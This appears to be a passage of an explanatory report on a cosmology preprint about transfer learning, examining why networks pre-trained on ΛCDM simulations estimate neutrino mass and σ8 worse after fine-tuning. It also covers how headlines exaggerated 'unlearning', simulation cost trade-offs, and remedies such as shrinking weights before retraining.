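The weight on s in the rule for σ has to fall from +1 to −0.25. It becomes negative because s is now used to correct l. If s is low compared with l, neutrinos must be heavy and l slightly understates σ, so the estimate has to be raised.

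The new rule for σ would also have been correct in pre-training, since 1.25σ − 0.25σ = σ. But nothing in the ΛCDM simulations favors it over the old rule, and the noise in l counts against it. Training on more ΛCDM simulations would only reinforce the old rule.

Fine-tuning on a few simulations may not fully teach the network the new rule. The preprint's networks train on batches of 32 simulations for at most 1,000 passes through the data. With 50 simulations, they get two updates per pass and at most 2,000 in total, compared with 44 per pass for the full set of 1,400. If the toy network stopped halfway between the two rules for σ, its weights would be 0.375 on s and 0.625 on l, and it would estimate σ as 0.70 instead of 0.80.

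A network trained from scratch has no wrong rule to correct. In this example, if its weights start near zero, they are about 1.27 from the correct ones in a straight line, while the pre-trained weights are 1.77 away. With enough neutrino simulations, both networks would learn the same rule. In the study, too, pre-training does harm only when simulations are scarce.

The real network has hidden layers and 79 inputs, so its rules are far more complicated. Its σ8 also describes the clumping of all matter, including neutrinos, so it overlaps with neutrino mass less neatly than σ does with m.

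### Which parts of the spectrum did each network use?

Krishnaraj and colleagues examined the real networks with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP gives each input an importance value for a single prediction, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. As *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains, the payout is the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The players here are the 79 numbers in the spectrum. If a network's average estimate of σ8 is 0.80 and its estimate for one universe is 0.86, the 79 SHAP values for that universe add up to 0.06.

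When a rule adds up weighted inputs that vary independently, the SHAP value of each input is its weight times its distance from its average. If s in the toy example is 0.1 above average, this raises the estimate of σ by 0.1 under the old rule and lowers the estimate by 0.025 under the new one. A SHAP plot would show the change as a reversal of sign.

Krishnaraj and colleagues compared a network pre-trained on 22,000 ΛCDM simulations with one fine-tuned on 50 neutrino simulations, both using the marked spectrum. In the pre-trained network, the small-scale bands strongly influenced the estimates of σ8 and Ωm, and high small-scale power raised the estimate of σ8. After fine-tuning, those bands influenced the estimate of neutrino mass. They still affected σ8, but high power in them now lowered its estimate, and the network relied more on large scales to estimate σ8. The estimate of Ωm depended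 less on small scales, while its dependence on large scales kept much the same pattern.

In the preprint, "unlearn" means that during fine-tuning, the network weakens or reverses a link it had made between small-scale power and σ8, and uses the same bands to estimate neutrino mass. This happens through ordinary training on the new simulations, with no separate step that deletes knowledge. The network can keep most of what it learned in pre-training, including the large-scale pattern for Ωm.

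The reversal for σ8 matches the toy example, but the result for neutrino mass at first does not. High small-scale power means lighter neutrinos in the toy example, but it raised the fine-tuned network's estimate of neutrino mass. The preprint describes neutrinos as suppressing small-scale power and does not explain why the network's response has the opposite sign.

One possible reason is that the marked spectrum measures clumping after reweighting, so heavier neutrinos need not lower it. If both minus signs in the toy equations become plus signs, the rule for mass becomes m = 2.5(s − l), and high small-scale power now means heavier neutrinos. The rule for σ is still 1.25l − 0.25s, so the reversal for σ8 does not depend on whether neutrinos raise or lower the power, as long as they change small scales more than large ones. A network with only 50 neutrino simulations may also have learned a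 poor rule for mass, which SHAP would describe as accurately as a good one.

### Why did the ordinary power spectrum cause no such harm?

Pre-training did not do more harm with the ordinary power spectrum, even though neutrino mass and σ8 are harder to separate there. According to the preprint, this is because the ordinary spectrum contains too little information about neutrino mass for introducing neutrino mass to confuse the network.

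The toy example suggests why. Suppose l is too noisy to use, so the network has only s. If σ is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.0, and m between 0 and 1, the best straight-line rule for σ gives s a weight of about +0.4. The old link becomes weaker but keeps its sign, so fine-tuning has less to undo. The weight on s has to become negative only when l is good enough to separate the two parameters.

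The networks that used the ordinary spectrum also estimated neutrino mass barely better than guessing, so pre-training could hardly have made that estimate much worse. The σ8 result is stronger evidence because these networks had plenty of accuracy to lose. Their typical error was about 0.01 to 0.04, compared with 0.12 from guessing. Pre-training did not noticeably reduce that accuracy, including in the modified-gravity test, which also included massive neutrinos.

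The harm therefore requires both degeneracy and data with enough information to separate the two parameters. With such data, a network trained from scratch can begin to separate them while the pre-trained one is still correcting its old rule.

Real surveys may be closer to the ordinary-spectrum case. For *Beware of Fake νs*, Bayer and colleagues simulated one universe with a neutrino mass of 0.15 eV and another with massless neutrinos, whose starting conditions they adjusted to imitate the effect of neutrinos on the present-day power spectrum. The two maps of cold dark matter were almost identical down to wavelengths of about 6 megaparsecs/h, and so were their marked spectra. The marked spectra of the halos, where galaxies form, did not differ significantly either. For the three-dimensional map of all matter, including neutrinos, the marked spectra differed on every scale, but current surveys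 cannot observe that map.

Much of the marked spectrum's extra information about neutrinos thus comes from a map that is available only in simulations. Krishnaraj and colleagues suggest that transfer may be easier with galaxy maps or weak lensing, because these are less sensitive to neutrino mass, but they did not test this. Lower sensitivity would also mean that such data, taken at one moment in cosmic time, contain less information about neutrino mass. Bayer, Banerjee and Seljak point out that observations from several times should help, since the real and imitation universes match at only one time, but the transfer-learning study used a single snapshot.

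### Did unlearning cause the harm?

The SHAP results fit the explanation, but they compare two finished networks and cannot show what caused the larger errors. The networks' training data differed in both physics and amount. The most useful comparison would be with a network trained from scratch on the same 50 simulations, but the preprint shows no SHAP plot for one. If that network also linked high small-scale power to a low σ8, the reversal would be part of the correct rule, as in the toy example. Seeing the reversal in the fine-tuned network would then be a sign that fine-tuning was working, and the larger errors would come from whatever the network had not yet corrected.

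SHAP also has trouble with inputs that vary together. Its general-purpose versions assume that inputs are independent, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), and the preprint does not say which version the researchers used. Massara and colleagues found that random variations in different bands are less correlated in the marked spectrum than in the ordinary one. But a change in σ8 alters many bands at once, so SHAP can attribute to one band an effect that comes from several.

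In *What does the Marked Power Spectrum Measure?*, Philcox, Massara and Spergel (2020) showed that the mark also mixes information from small-scale structure into the spectrum's large-scale bands. When the fine-tuned network relies more on large scales for σ8, it may therefore still be using small-scale structure indirectly.

Another experiment in the preprint comes closer to testing the cause. The researchers froze a pre-trained network, so that it could not unlearn anything, and trained a new network to estimate all six parameters from the ten numbers produced by the frozen network's last hidden layer. With fewer than 100 neutrino simulations, this design did about as well as the others, but with many it did worse, and with the marked spectrum even its total error was higher than that of a network trained from scratch. We would expect this if unlearning is necessary, but freezing also prevents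 the network from recovering information it discarded in pre-training. If the toy network passed on only s, later training could not recover m, whether or not σ had been confused with it.

The low learning rates in fine-tuning may also have made some networks change too slowly to correct the old rule, as seems to have happened in the earlier work on simulations with gas and stars. A low rate alone would not explain why the harm appeared with the marked spectrum but not the ordinary one, though it could have prolonged the old rule's effect.

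A more direct test would be to pre-train a network on ΛCDM simulations that all have the same σ8. The network could still learn about the other four parameters, but it could not learn to link small-scale power to σ8. If the preprint's explanation is right, most of the harm should disappear, apart from any caused by a similar confusion with Ωm. The preprint reports no such experiment.

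## Does the study propose unlearning as a remedy?

No, Krishnaraj and colleagues cite unlearning in the preprint as part of the explanation for the larger errors, but they neither recommend it nor test it as a separate step. The idea that AI must forget old physics before it can find anything new comes from publicity about the journal article. The remedy they test is a change in the network's design. One of the three designs harmed the neutrino estimates less than the other two, but it still harmed them.

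### How "unlearn" became "must unlearn"

The preprint uses the word "unlearn" four times, once in the main text and three times in the appendix, always about the neutrino test with the marked power spectrum. According to the main text, during fine-tuning the pre-trained network "has to unlearn some of these features", meaning the ones it associates with σ8. The appendix gives this as the reason for the loss of accuracy. The word does not appear in the abstract or the conclusions.

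SISSA Medialab, which publishes the journal with IOP Publishing, issued a press release on 10 June 2026 titled "To discover new physics, AI may need to 'unlearn' the old one". "May need to" is more cautious than the preprint's "has to", but the title broadens the claim from a few features that one network used to estimate one parameter to old physics as a whole and the discovery of new physics in general.

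Some outlets kept the broad claim but dropped the caution. Of the ten headlines about the study in SISSA Medialab's press review, three repeat "may need to". Three others present forgetting as a requirement, including "AI Must Unlearn Old Physics for New Discoveries" and an Italian one that means "AI can look for new physics, but it has to forget something". The other four are about the savings in simulations, and two of those also warn about blind spots or missed physics.

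ScienceBlog went a little further, writing in its headline that the AI "First Has to Forget" the old physics. In the study, the network forgets and learns at the same time during ordinary fine-tuning, not in two steps as the headline suggests. The article itself more accurately describes the network as reassigning features from one parameter to the other.

The "must" headlines are right in one narrow case. A pre-trained network has to change how it uses small-scale power to measure neutrino mass well from the marked spectrum, but this doesn't hold for new physics in general. In the test with equilateral non-Gaussianity, pre-training improved the estimate of the new parameter because most of what the network had learned about ΛCDM was still correct. Forgetting ΛCDM first would have removed that advantage.

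### What the researchers recommend

Krishnaraj called negative transfer something "we need to be aware of and try to mitigate", according to ScienceBlog. Bayer told Gizmodo that when a model carries knowledge from one setting to another, "we need to understand what it has carried over". The preprint ends by warning that pre-training may hinder the discovery of new physics "if not carefully safeguarded", but it does not specify the safeguards.

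Both researchers also stressed that the network does not fail at random. This is useful because cosmologists can often work out which parameters are degenerate before any training, for example by calculating the smallest possible errors, as Massara and colleagues did. If a new parameter overlaps strongly with σ8 in the chosen data, a research group could train a second network from scratch on the same simulations and compare the two networks on each parameter.

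Krishnaraj and colleagues suggest that combining their method with transfer from coarse simulations to detailed ones may also help, but they did not try this. They expect much the same pattern of gains and losses from a more sophisticated network, such as a normalizing flow, which gives a probability for every possible value of the parameters instead of a single estimate. They did not test that either. Gizmodo reports that the team next wants to find out which questions in cosmology benefit most from transfer learning.

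One website, Developments Today, quotes Bayer as proposing that models should forget on purpose, and prints another quotation about AI becoming overconfident in the standard model. Neither quotation is in the press release, and there are good reasons to distrust both. The site's version of Bayer's remark that transfer learning is "basically a shortcut" ends differently from the one in ScienceBlog. The article also lists SISSA Medialab, the publisher, among the institutions that carried out the research, and it gets the main result backwards. It reports that the network did badly when the new physics was very different from ΛCDM, but the harm appeared when the effects of the new physics closely resembled those of a ΛCDM parameter.

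### Three ways to reuse a pre-trained network

In the neutrino test, the researchers compared three designs that differ in which weights can change after pre-training and in where the neutrino mass estimate comes from.

| Design | Pre-trained weights | Source of the neutrino estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy node | All can change | A spare output that was there during pre-training | Best overall, but some harm with the marked spectrum |
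| No dummy node | All can change | An extra output that starts with random weights | Worse with many simulations, and sometimes more harm |
| Frozen network with a new head | None can change | A new network that receives ten numbers from the old one | Similar below about 100 simulations, worst with many |

In the frozen design, a second network, called the head, takes as input only the ten numbers that the frozen network's last hidden layer outputs. The researchers chose ten because it worked better than the other sizes they tried.

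Krishnaraj and colleagues attribute the poor result obtained with many simulations to the frozen weights, which they say tie the data too rigidly to ΛCDM. Pre-training did not require the network to keep information that mattered only for neutrinos, and the head cannot recover what is missing.

The toy example from the previous section, with small-scale power s = σ − 0.5m and large-scale power l = σ − 0.1m, gives a sense of how much this can hurt accuracy. If the frozen network passes on only s, and σ and m are spread over the same ranges as before, the best straight-line rule for m based on s has a typical error of about 0.18 eV, compared with 0.29 eV for guessing. A network that still received both numbers would eventually get m exactly right, while the frozen one would stay at 0.18 eV. The real frozen network passes on ten numbers and surely keeps more information than this, but it has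 the same kind of limit.

With few simulations, the limit matters less because no design gets close to its best performance. Having fewer inputs can also be an advantage. A straight-line rule with 79 inputs has 80 numbers to fit, counting a constant, and 50 simulations are not enough to determine them. A rule with ten inputs has only 11. This may be why the frozen design kept up with the others below about 100 simulations, although the real networks are more complicated than straight-line rules.

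The two designs without frozen weights are much more alike. The dummy node should not affect what the hidden layers learn in pre-training, so both networks start fine-tuning with the same link between small-scale power and σ8 and have just as much to unlearn. The dummy node may still help by making the start of fine-tuning less disruptive. An output with random weights begins with poor guesses about neutrino mass, and correcting those large errors also changes the hidden layers, which could damage parts that were still useful.

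The preprint's abstract credits the best performance to "bottleneck structures", by which the researchers mean the dummy nodes. They chose these nodes because of earlier work on spare units and bottlenecks. The term can be confusing because a bottleneck usually means a narrow layer that forces a network to compress its data, which sounds like the ten-unit layer of the frozen design.

The comparison is fairly limited. The published results for the two alternative designs cover only massive neutrinos, and the researchers used dummy nodes for all other tests. The error bars show the spread among the ten best networks at each point, but not how much the ranking would change with a different set of 50 neutrino simulations, which could matter when the differences are small. The poor result for the frozen design with many simulations is more convincing because there is a clear reason to expect it.

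### Does leaving out the small scales help?

ScienceBlog reports another test that is not in the preprint. When the researchers removed the small scales, where neutrino mass and σ8 have similar effects, the confusion disappeared. The article treats this as very strong confirmation that this degeneracy caused the harm.

It supports that explanation but would make a poor remedy. Without s, the network in the toy example has only l. Its rule for σ hardly needs to change, because the best weight on l falls only from 1 in pre-training to about 0.94 once neutrinos have mass. But the typical error on neutrino mass is then 0.28 eV, almost as bad as guessing. Pre-training does no harm because the network has hardly any accuracy to lose, much as with the ordinary power spectrum.

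A convincing remedy would have to keep the small scales and still let the pre-trained network perform as well as one trained from scratch on neutrino mass. None of the preprint's three designs did this with the marked spectrum when simulations were scarce.

### Three claims that the coverage runs together

Pre-training can make a network learn a new effect less accurately, as the study shows for neutrino mass under the conditions described earlier. The researchers gave the network the true neutrino mass of every simulation it trained on, so it only had to learn how that mass changes the data and didn't have to discover that neutrinos have mass.

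Tech Times' *Transfer Learning Slashes Cosmology AI Costs* (2026) overstates even this result in a subheading that says pre-trained networks "misclassify neutrino mass as a known clustering parameter". The networks estimate numbers and do not sort universes into classes. More importantly, the preprint's scores cannot show whether the estimates were too high or too low. If a network mistook the effect of heavy neutrinos for a change in σ8, its estimates of neutrino mass would tend to be too low, and its estimates of σ8 would be off in a consistent direction. But the scores use squared errors, which have no sign, so a network whose estimates were only more scattered could get the same score. The SHAP analysis makes a mix-up plausible, but it shows how the networks used their inputs, not the direction of their errors.

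Tech Times also writes that a pre-trained network with a few hundred new-physics simulations matched one trained from scratch on several thousand. That comparison was impossible because each new-physics set has at most about 1,430 simulations for training. The article says the same risk applies to every field where researchers use a pre-trained model to look beyond an established theory, including particle physics at the Large Hadron Collider. Krishnaraj and colleagues write only that their analysis "could inform" work in particle physics.

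The study did not test whether a network trained only on ΛCDM would overlook new physics in real data, because the researchers scored the networks on new physics only after training them on simulations that contained it. Many readers will still take the headlines about blind spots to mean that such a network would overlook it, and Gizmodo writes that the AI missed "potential clues" to physics beyond the standard model.

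The worry is still reasonable. A network trained only on ΛCDM has no working output for neutrino mass, so it would have to describe any universe with the five parameters it was trained to estimate. Like the old rule in the toy example, it could get σ8 badly wrong, and nothing in its output would reveal the mistake. But a cosmologist who fits a formula to the data and assumes massless neutrinos can get σ8 wrong in the same way, so the problem does not come from pre-training or from AI. Fine-tuning is meant to prevent the mistake by adding neutrino mass to the parameters the network can estimate.

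The preprint contains no test of whether forgetting would fix the problem. The failure of the frozen design shows that a network needs to be free to change, which ordinary fine-tuning already allows. It does not follow that making the network forget more, or sooner, would improve the estimates.

In a sense, the study includes the most extreme kind of forgetting, training from scratch, because a network that forgot everything would be back at random weights. Training from scratch avoids the harm to estimates of neutrino mass and σ8 but gives up the savings from pre-training. A useful method of deliberate forgetting would therefore have to remove the old link between small-scale power and σ8 while keeping what the network has learned about the other parameters.

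## What does retraining cost, and when do the savings outweigh it?

Simulations take up nearly all of the computing, because the network is tiny. Krishnaraj and colleagues counted simulations but didn't measure computing time or money, so any estimate of the total has to combine their counts with figures from other papers. By those estimates, pre-training is well worth it if somebody else has already made the ΛCDM simulations. A group that has to make its own will usually save computing overall only if the new physics takes much more computing to simulate than ΛCDM, or if several projects share the ΛCDM simulations.

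### How long does the training take?

The largest network the researchers' search allowed has 79 inputs, three hidden layers of 500 units and six outputs, or about 540,000 weights. *How many simulations do we need for simulation-based inference in cosmology?* describes training a network about four times as large on the power spectra of Quijote's smaller ΛCDM set. Roughly 47,000 updates took about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, fine-tuning on 50 simulations would take less than three minutes, since it involves at most 2,000 updates. Pre-training on 22,000 simulations could involve up to 688,000 updates, which would take about 15 hours.

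The search for good settings repeats the training up to 100 times, so fine-tuning might take four hours in total and pre-training up to 1,500. The real times were probably much shorter, because the search abandons poor settings early and training stops once the validation error stops improving. Even 1,500 GPU-hours would cost little compared with the simulations. Running 22,000 simulations at about 500 processor hours each takes 11 million processor hours. If a GPU-hour cost a hundred times as much as an hour on an ordinary processor core, training would still add less than 2% to the cost of the simulations.

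### What does one simulation cost?

Cosmologists measure computing time in CPU-hours, each equal to one processor core working for an hour. Quijote's first 44,100 simulations took more than 35 million CPU-hours, or about 800 each. A typical simulation takes less than that average, which is raised by 2,100 simulations with eight times the standard number of particles. If computing time rises in proportion to the number of particles, the totals from Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues imply about 530 CPU-hours for a standard ΛCDM simulation and about 1,060 for one with massive neutrinos, which has a second set of particles. *NECOLA* (2021), which presents a neural network that imitates full simulations, gives a similar average of about 500 CPU-hours for the Quijote simulations it used, including some with massive neutrinos.

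Simulating modified gravity takes more work per particle because the code has to solve an equation for a new field to find the extra force. Screening makes that equation highly nonlinear, and the code solves it by starting from a guess and correcting it repeatedly. *Towards unveiling the large-scale nature of gravity with the wavelet scattering transform* (2024) notes that this process converges slowly, so the simulations need significantly more computation.

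Estimates of the increase vary. Adamek, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Euclid preparation. Simulations and nonlinearities beyond ΛCDM*, compared several simulation codes. Most needed around 1,000 CPU-hours for ΛCDM. The codes that solved the full equation for f(R) gravity, including MG-Gadget, which also produced Quijote's modified-gravity set, needed about ten times as many CPU-hours for f(R) as for ΛCDM. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the simulations ran on different machines with different settings. Ruan, Hernández-Aguayo and colleagues (2021), in *Fast full N-body simulations of generic modified gravity*, report that modified-gravity simulations usually take 2 to about 10 times as much computing time as ΛCDM simulations. Their own, much faster code takes 3 to 5 times as much.

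*MG-NECOLA* (Orjuela-Quintana, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) gives about 500 CPU-hours for one of Quijote's modified-gravity simulations. *NECOLA* gives the same figure for simulations with ordinary gravity, which would mean that solving the extra equation for modified gravity takes no additional computing time. Both figures are round numbers from papers that did not set out to compare the two kinds of simulation, so it is more believable that modified-gravity simulations take 2 to 10 times as many CPU-hours.

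More detailed simulations can take far more computing time. The project behind *FORGE* (2021), which predicts the power spectrum in f(R) gravity, used about 3 million core-hours for 100 simulations. They averaged about 30,000 core-hours each, although each covers a cube only half as wide as Quijote's.

### When does pre-training pay for itself?

Let the cost of one ΛCDM simulation be 1, and let a simulation with new physics cost c. Training from scratch on N new-physics simulations then costs cN. Transfer learning uses P simulations of ΛCDM and a smaller number, n, with new physics, so it costs P + cn. It is cheaper than training from scratch when

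P < c(N − n)

The ΛCDM simulations must therefore cost less than the new-physics simulations they replace.

Suppose that training from scratch takes 1,400 simulations, about as many as the neutrino and modified-gravity sets provide for training. Suppose pre-training cuts this tenfold to 140, and c is 10. These are favorable round numbers, and the study did not measure this combination.

| Approach | ΛCDM simulations to make | New-physics simulations to make | Total cost, in ΛCDM simulations |
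|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 0 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Transfer with a small new archive | 2,000 | 140 | 3,400 |
| Transfer with a large new archive | 22,000 | 140 | 23,400 |
| Transfer with an existing archive | 0 | 140 | 1,400 |

If only one project uses the large archive, building it takes more simulations than it saves. But ΛCDM simulations contain no particular kind of new physics, so many projects can use the same archive. Each project in this example saves 12,600 simulations, so a new archive of 22,000 produces a net saving once a second project uses it. The two projects would need 24,800 simulations in total, including the archive, compared with 28,000 for training both networks from scratch.

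The result depends strongly on c, as the next table shows for the same tenfold reduction.

| Cost of a new-physics simulation (c) | Saving per project | Projects needed to repay 2,000 ΛCDM simulations | Projects needed to repay 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 2,520 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 6,300 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 12,600 | 1 | 2 |

The figures for the small archive are somewhat optimistic, because pre-training on 2,000 simulations helped less in the study than pre-training on 22,000. But when c is 10, the small archive has to save only 200 of the 1,400 new-physics simulations to break even, which leaves a wide margin for a weaker effect. When c is 2, roughly the value for massive neutrinos, it has to save 1,000, which is much less certain.

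The saving also depends on how much accuracy a project needs. Pre-training made little difference with the largest training sets, so a group that wants the best accuracy those sets allow may save far less than one that can accept a larger error.

### What if the archive already exists?

Krishnaraj and colleagues used public ΛCDM simulations from the Quijote archive, so they did not have to make their own. *Big Sobol Sequence*, the archive's online guide, explains that the Quijote team has already calculated the power spectrum for each simulation at 11 moments in cosmic history. Anyone who wants to pre-train on the ordinary power spectrum can download it. The marked power spectrum takes a little more work, but the archive includes the density maps needed to calculate it.

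At about 500 CPU-hours each, this archive's 32,768 simulations would have taken some 16 million CPU-hours. Half of them were ready in January 2024, and the team expected to finish the rest by that summer. The team built the archive to find out how many simulations a network needs to extract all the information in a power spectrum, so transfer learning does not have to save enough computing time to justify it.

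A ready-made archive is not always a perfect match. The ΛCDM simulations in this one use a more accurate method for placing the particles at the start, and slightly stricter settings for calculating forces, than the neutrino and modified-gravity sets do. During fine-tuning, the network has to adjust to these technical differences as well as to the new physics. The differences are probably minor for a power spectrum on the scales the study used, but they could be too large for a project that needs finer detail or realistic galaxies. The group would then have to produce a new archive.

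### How much do the validation and test sets add?

The calculation so far includes only the simulations used for training. In the neutrino test, the researchers always set aside another 600. With those included, the example requires 2,000 new-physics simulations for training from scratch and 740 for transfer learning, a reduction by a factor of 2.7 instead of 10.

Both approaches need the same 600 simulations, so the difference between them is still 1,260 and the break-even point does not change. But no amount of pre-training could bring the total below 600.

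A group could set fewer simulations aside. With 140 for training, it would need only 30 for validation and 30 for testing if it kept the study's proportions of 70%, 15% and 15%. But small sets give unreliable scores. If the network's errors follow a bell curve, an MSE from 300 simulations is uncertain by about 8%, and one from 30 by about 26%. The larger uncertainty could easily hide the difference between a pre-trained network and one trained from scratch.

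Cross-validation would help because every simulation would contribute to both training and testing. The group would divide its simulations into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. This would require five times as much training, which hardly matters for a network this small.

A new ΛCDM archive also needs validation and test simulations. In the example with c = 10, a group that had to run all 32,768 simulations would need three projects instead of two to recoup the computing time.

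### Does the money go to the right parameter?

The tenfold reduction refers to the total error over all parameters, but someone measuring neutrino mass cares mainly about the error on that one parameter. The break-even rule also works for a single parameter if N and n are the numbers of simulations needed to measure it equally well.

With the ordinary power spectrum, pre-training hardly changed the error on neutrino mass, so N and n are about equal and c(N − n) is close to zero. Paying for a new archive would waste money, however expensive the neutrino simulations were. With the marked power spectrum and few simulations, the pre-trained network would need more of them than one trained from scratch, so c(N − n) is negative and pre-training would raise the total cost even if the archive were free.

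The next table shows how much compute each kind of simulation likely needs and what happened to the new parameter. The third column assumes that pre-training replaces nine tenths of the available training simulations.

| New physics | Likely c | Saving from a tenfold reduction, in ΛCDM simulations | Did pre-training improve the new parameter with the ordinary spectrum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive neutrinos | About 2 | About 2,500 | Little or not at all |
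| Modified gravity | 2 to 10 | About 2,600 to 12,900 | Little or not at all |
| Equilateral non-Gaussianity | About 1 | About 630 | Yes |

Non-Gaussianity should add little computation because it changes only the ripples at the start of the simulation. After that, the code calculates ordinary gravity, as it does for ΛCDM.

The only new parameter that pre-training helped to measure, equilateral fNL, belongs to the physics that takes the least compute to simulate. Making 2,000 ΛCDM simulations to avoid making 630 others that each need the same compute would be wasteful, so pre-training makes sense there only because the archive already exists. Modified gravity simulations need a lot of compute, but pre-training improved the measurement of ordinary parameters such as Ωm rather than new ones. That could still be worth the compute if the aim is to measure those parameters without assuming that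 general relativity is correct.

### Are approximate simulations a better use of the budget?

Groups that study modified gravity can also save computing time by running less accurate simulations. One program for this, MG-PICOLA, uses formulas for the largest scales and a simplified calculation for the rest. According to Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues, one simulation takes about 1,000 CPU-seconds, and a full one takes around 1,800 times as long. MG-PICOLA starts to noticeably underestimate clustering at wavenumbers above 0.5 h per megaparsec, the upper limit of the transfer-learning study's data.

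At that rate, 22,000 approximate simulations would take about 6,100 CPU-hours, as much as a dozen full ones. A group could pre-train a network on approximate simulations that already include modified gravity, then fine-tune it on a small number of full simulations. Because fR0 would vary in the training data from the beginning, the network would be less likely to learn a rule that new physics later makes wrong. Krishnaraj and colleagues did not try this. Yamamoto and Bayer's success with approximate simulations of ordinary gravity suggests that it could work, though they used a different program and did not have to measure any new physics.

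For the ordinary power spectrum, researchers can also use an emulator, a program that learns from a limited number of simulations to predict the spectrum for any choice of parameters. Adamek and colleagues report that building an f(R) emulator from detailed simulations takes about 3.5 to 4 million CPU-hours, while using approximate simulations can reduce this to a few thousand. Emulators built from approximate simulations predict how much modified gravity changes the spectrum relative to ΛCDM, and are generally less accurate. With a good emulator, researchers can compare predicted and observed spectra directly and may not need a network to infer the parameters.

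Pre-training on ΛCDM is therefore most useful when full simulations take a lot of computing time and no good approximation or emulator exists. The savings look largest for modified gravity with the ordinary power spectrum, but good approximations and emulators exist for that case.

### What should a group do if it suspects a degeneracy?

Suppose a group has 50 neutrino simulations and a network pre-trained on ΛCDM, but worries that the network will confuse neutrino mass with σ8. The group can fine-tune the network anyway, train a new one from scratch, run more simulations, or choose a different summary of the data.

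Training from scratch on the same 50 simulations takes a few hours of computing at most, so the group can easily try both approaches and compare the results. It could also take σ8 and neutrino mass from the new network and the remaining parameters from the pre-trained one, although the study did not test this combination. With the marked power spectrum, pre-training brought no significant advantage to offset the harm, so a group using that summary should start from scratch.

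More neutrino simulations would help both networks and should eventually remove the harm, but they require more computing than any other remedy. Going from 50 to 500 would take nearly half a million CPU-hours, at an estimated 1,060 per simulation. *How many simulations do we need for simulation-based inference in cosmology?* gives a rough idea of the benefit. Its error score is the sum of the logarithms of the mean squared errors for five ΛCDM parameters, and the gap between this score and its theoretical minimum shrinks in proportion to N^−0.39, where N is the number of simulations. Halving the gap takes about six times as many simulations, and ten times as many leave about 41% of it. If the minimum is high, as it is for neutrino mass in the ordinary power spectrum, even a huge training set cannot give a good measurement.

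A different summary can lower that minimum without new simulations. The group could add counts of halos and voids, or use power spectra from several moments in cosmic history. Quijote's ΛCDM archive and neutrino simulations include the same five moments, from about 2 billion years after the Big Bang to the present, and Quijote's *Modified Gravity* reports that the f(R) simulations do too. Five spectra of 79 numbers each would give the network 395 inputs instead of 79.

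Switching to a richer summary carries two risks. A network with more inputs usually needs more training simulations, and the harm from pre-training appeared with the more informative of the study's two summaries. A group that switches should therefore compare the two networks again. Before using half a million CPU-hours on more simulations, it can also train both networks on 25 and then 50 simulations to see how quickly their errors fall.

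## Would making a network forget on purpose work better?

Making a network forget on purpose would probably not work better in the sense that the headlines suggest. Deleting the information a network has learned about σ8 would remove something it still needs, and resetting its weights partway would weaken useful rules along with the wrong one. A more promising idea is to include universes with massive neutrinos in pre-training, so that the network never learns the narrow rule. Krishnaraj and colleagues tested none of these approaches, so the case for or against each has to come from other fields and from the toy example.

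### Why deleting knowledge is the wrong fix

Machine unlearning refers to methods for removing the influence of chosen training data or knowledge from a trained model. A company might use it when a customer withdraws personal data, or to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon. Ideally, the model then behaves as though it had never seen the material. Retraining without the material would achieve this but takes too long for a large model, so researchers look for quicker approximations.

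In the neutrino test, it is hard to say which data the network should forget, because every ΛCDM simulation supports the link it learned between small-scale power and σ8. Within ΛCDM, that link is correct. Removing the influence of all those simulations would amount to training from scratch. That takes only minutes for a network this small, so an approximate method of forgetting is unnecessary.

Targeted forgetting could instead stop the network from using small scales to estimate σ8. But a universe with massive neutrinos still has a σ8, which the network has to measure. In the toy example, the small-scale power s needs a weight of −0.25 in the rule for σ and −2.5 in the rule for neutrino mass. Deleting the old link sets the first weight to zero and doesn't help set the second. The network would still have to learn that a low s can have two causes, and how to use the large-scale power l to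 divide the effect between them.

### Shrinking the weights before retraining

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, describe a trick that comes closer to what the neutrino network needs, although they designed it for another problem. Companies often have to update a network as new data arrive. Ash and Adams found that continuing to train from the existing weights, the obvious approach, often gives a worse network than starting over.

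In one test, an image classifier trained first on half of a standard set of small photographs and then on the whole set. It labeled 51.7% of unseen photographs correctly, compared with 56.2% for a network that trained on the whole set from random weights. With a different training algorithm, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. Both halves came from the same collection, so nothing the network learned from the first half conflicted with the second.

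Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", changes every weight before the next round of training:

new weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise

The factor λ ranges from 0, where the network starts over, to 1, where it keeps its old weights. In a test where photographs arrived 1,000 at a time, a network with a λ of 0.6 was as accurate as one that started over and took much less time to train.

Ash and Adams suggest that the trick works by balancing the influence of old and new examples. A network that keeps its old weights makes smaller errors on familiar photographs than on new ones, so the new photographs dominate the changes to the weights. Shrinking the weights makes the network less certain about all the photographs. In many classifiers, it doesn't change how the network ranks the possible labels, including its first choice.

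The cosmology network would lose more than a network that chooses labels, because it estimates numbers. With three hidden layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the signal that reaches the output by λ⁴. At λ = 0.3, less than 1% of the signal remains, and the network's estimates would be nearly at the middle of the range for every universe. The relative strengths of the signals within each hidden layer would stay the same, so retraining could still use them.

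Ash and Adams also tried the trick on networks that had first trained on a different set of images, which is closer to transfer learning. Pre-training often helped when there were few new images, but training from scratch often worked better when there were many. Networks shrunk with λ = 0.3 did at least as well as the better of these two methods. The trick is therefore worth trying on neutrinos, since it would take only minutes and a group would not need to know beforehand whether pre-training helps.

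However, the harm in those image tests usually appeared when new data were plentiful, while in the neutrino test it appeared when new data were scarce. The two problems probably have different causes, so a fix for one may not work for the other.

### What shrinking does to one wrong weight

In the toy example, the weight on s in the rule for σ has to fall from +1 to −0.25. If we ignore the noise, shrinking with λ = 0.3 reduces the weight to 0.3, which leaves a gap of 0.55 instead of 1.25. If fine-tuning on a few simulations then closed half of the remaining gap, the weight would end at about 0.03, compared with 0.375 without shrinking. Shrinking helps, but no λ between 0 and 1 can make a positive weight negative, so the network still has to learn the change of sign from the neutrino simulations.

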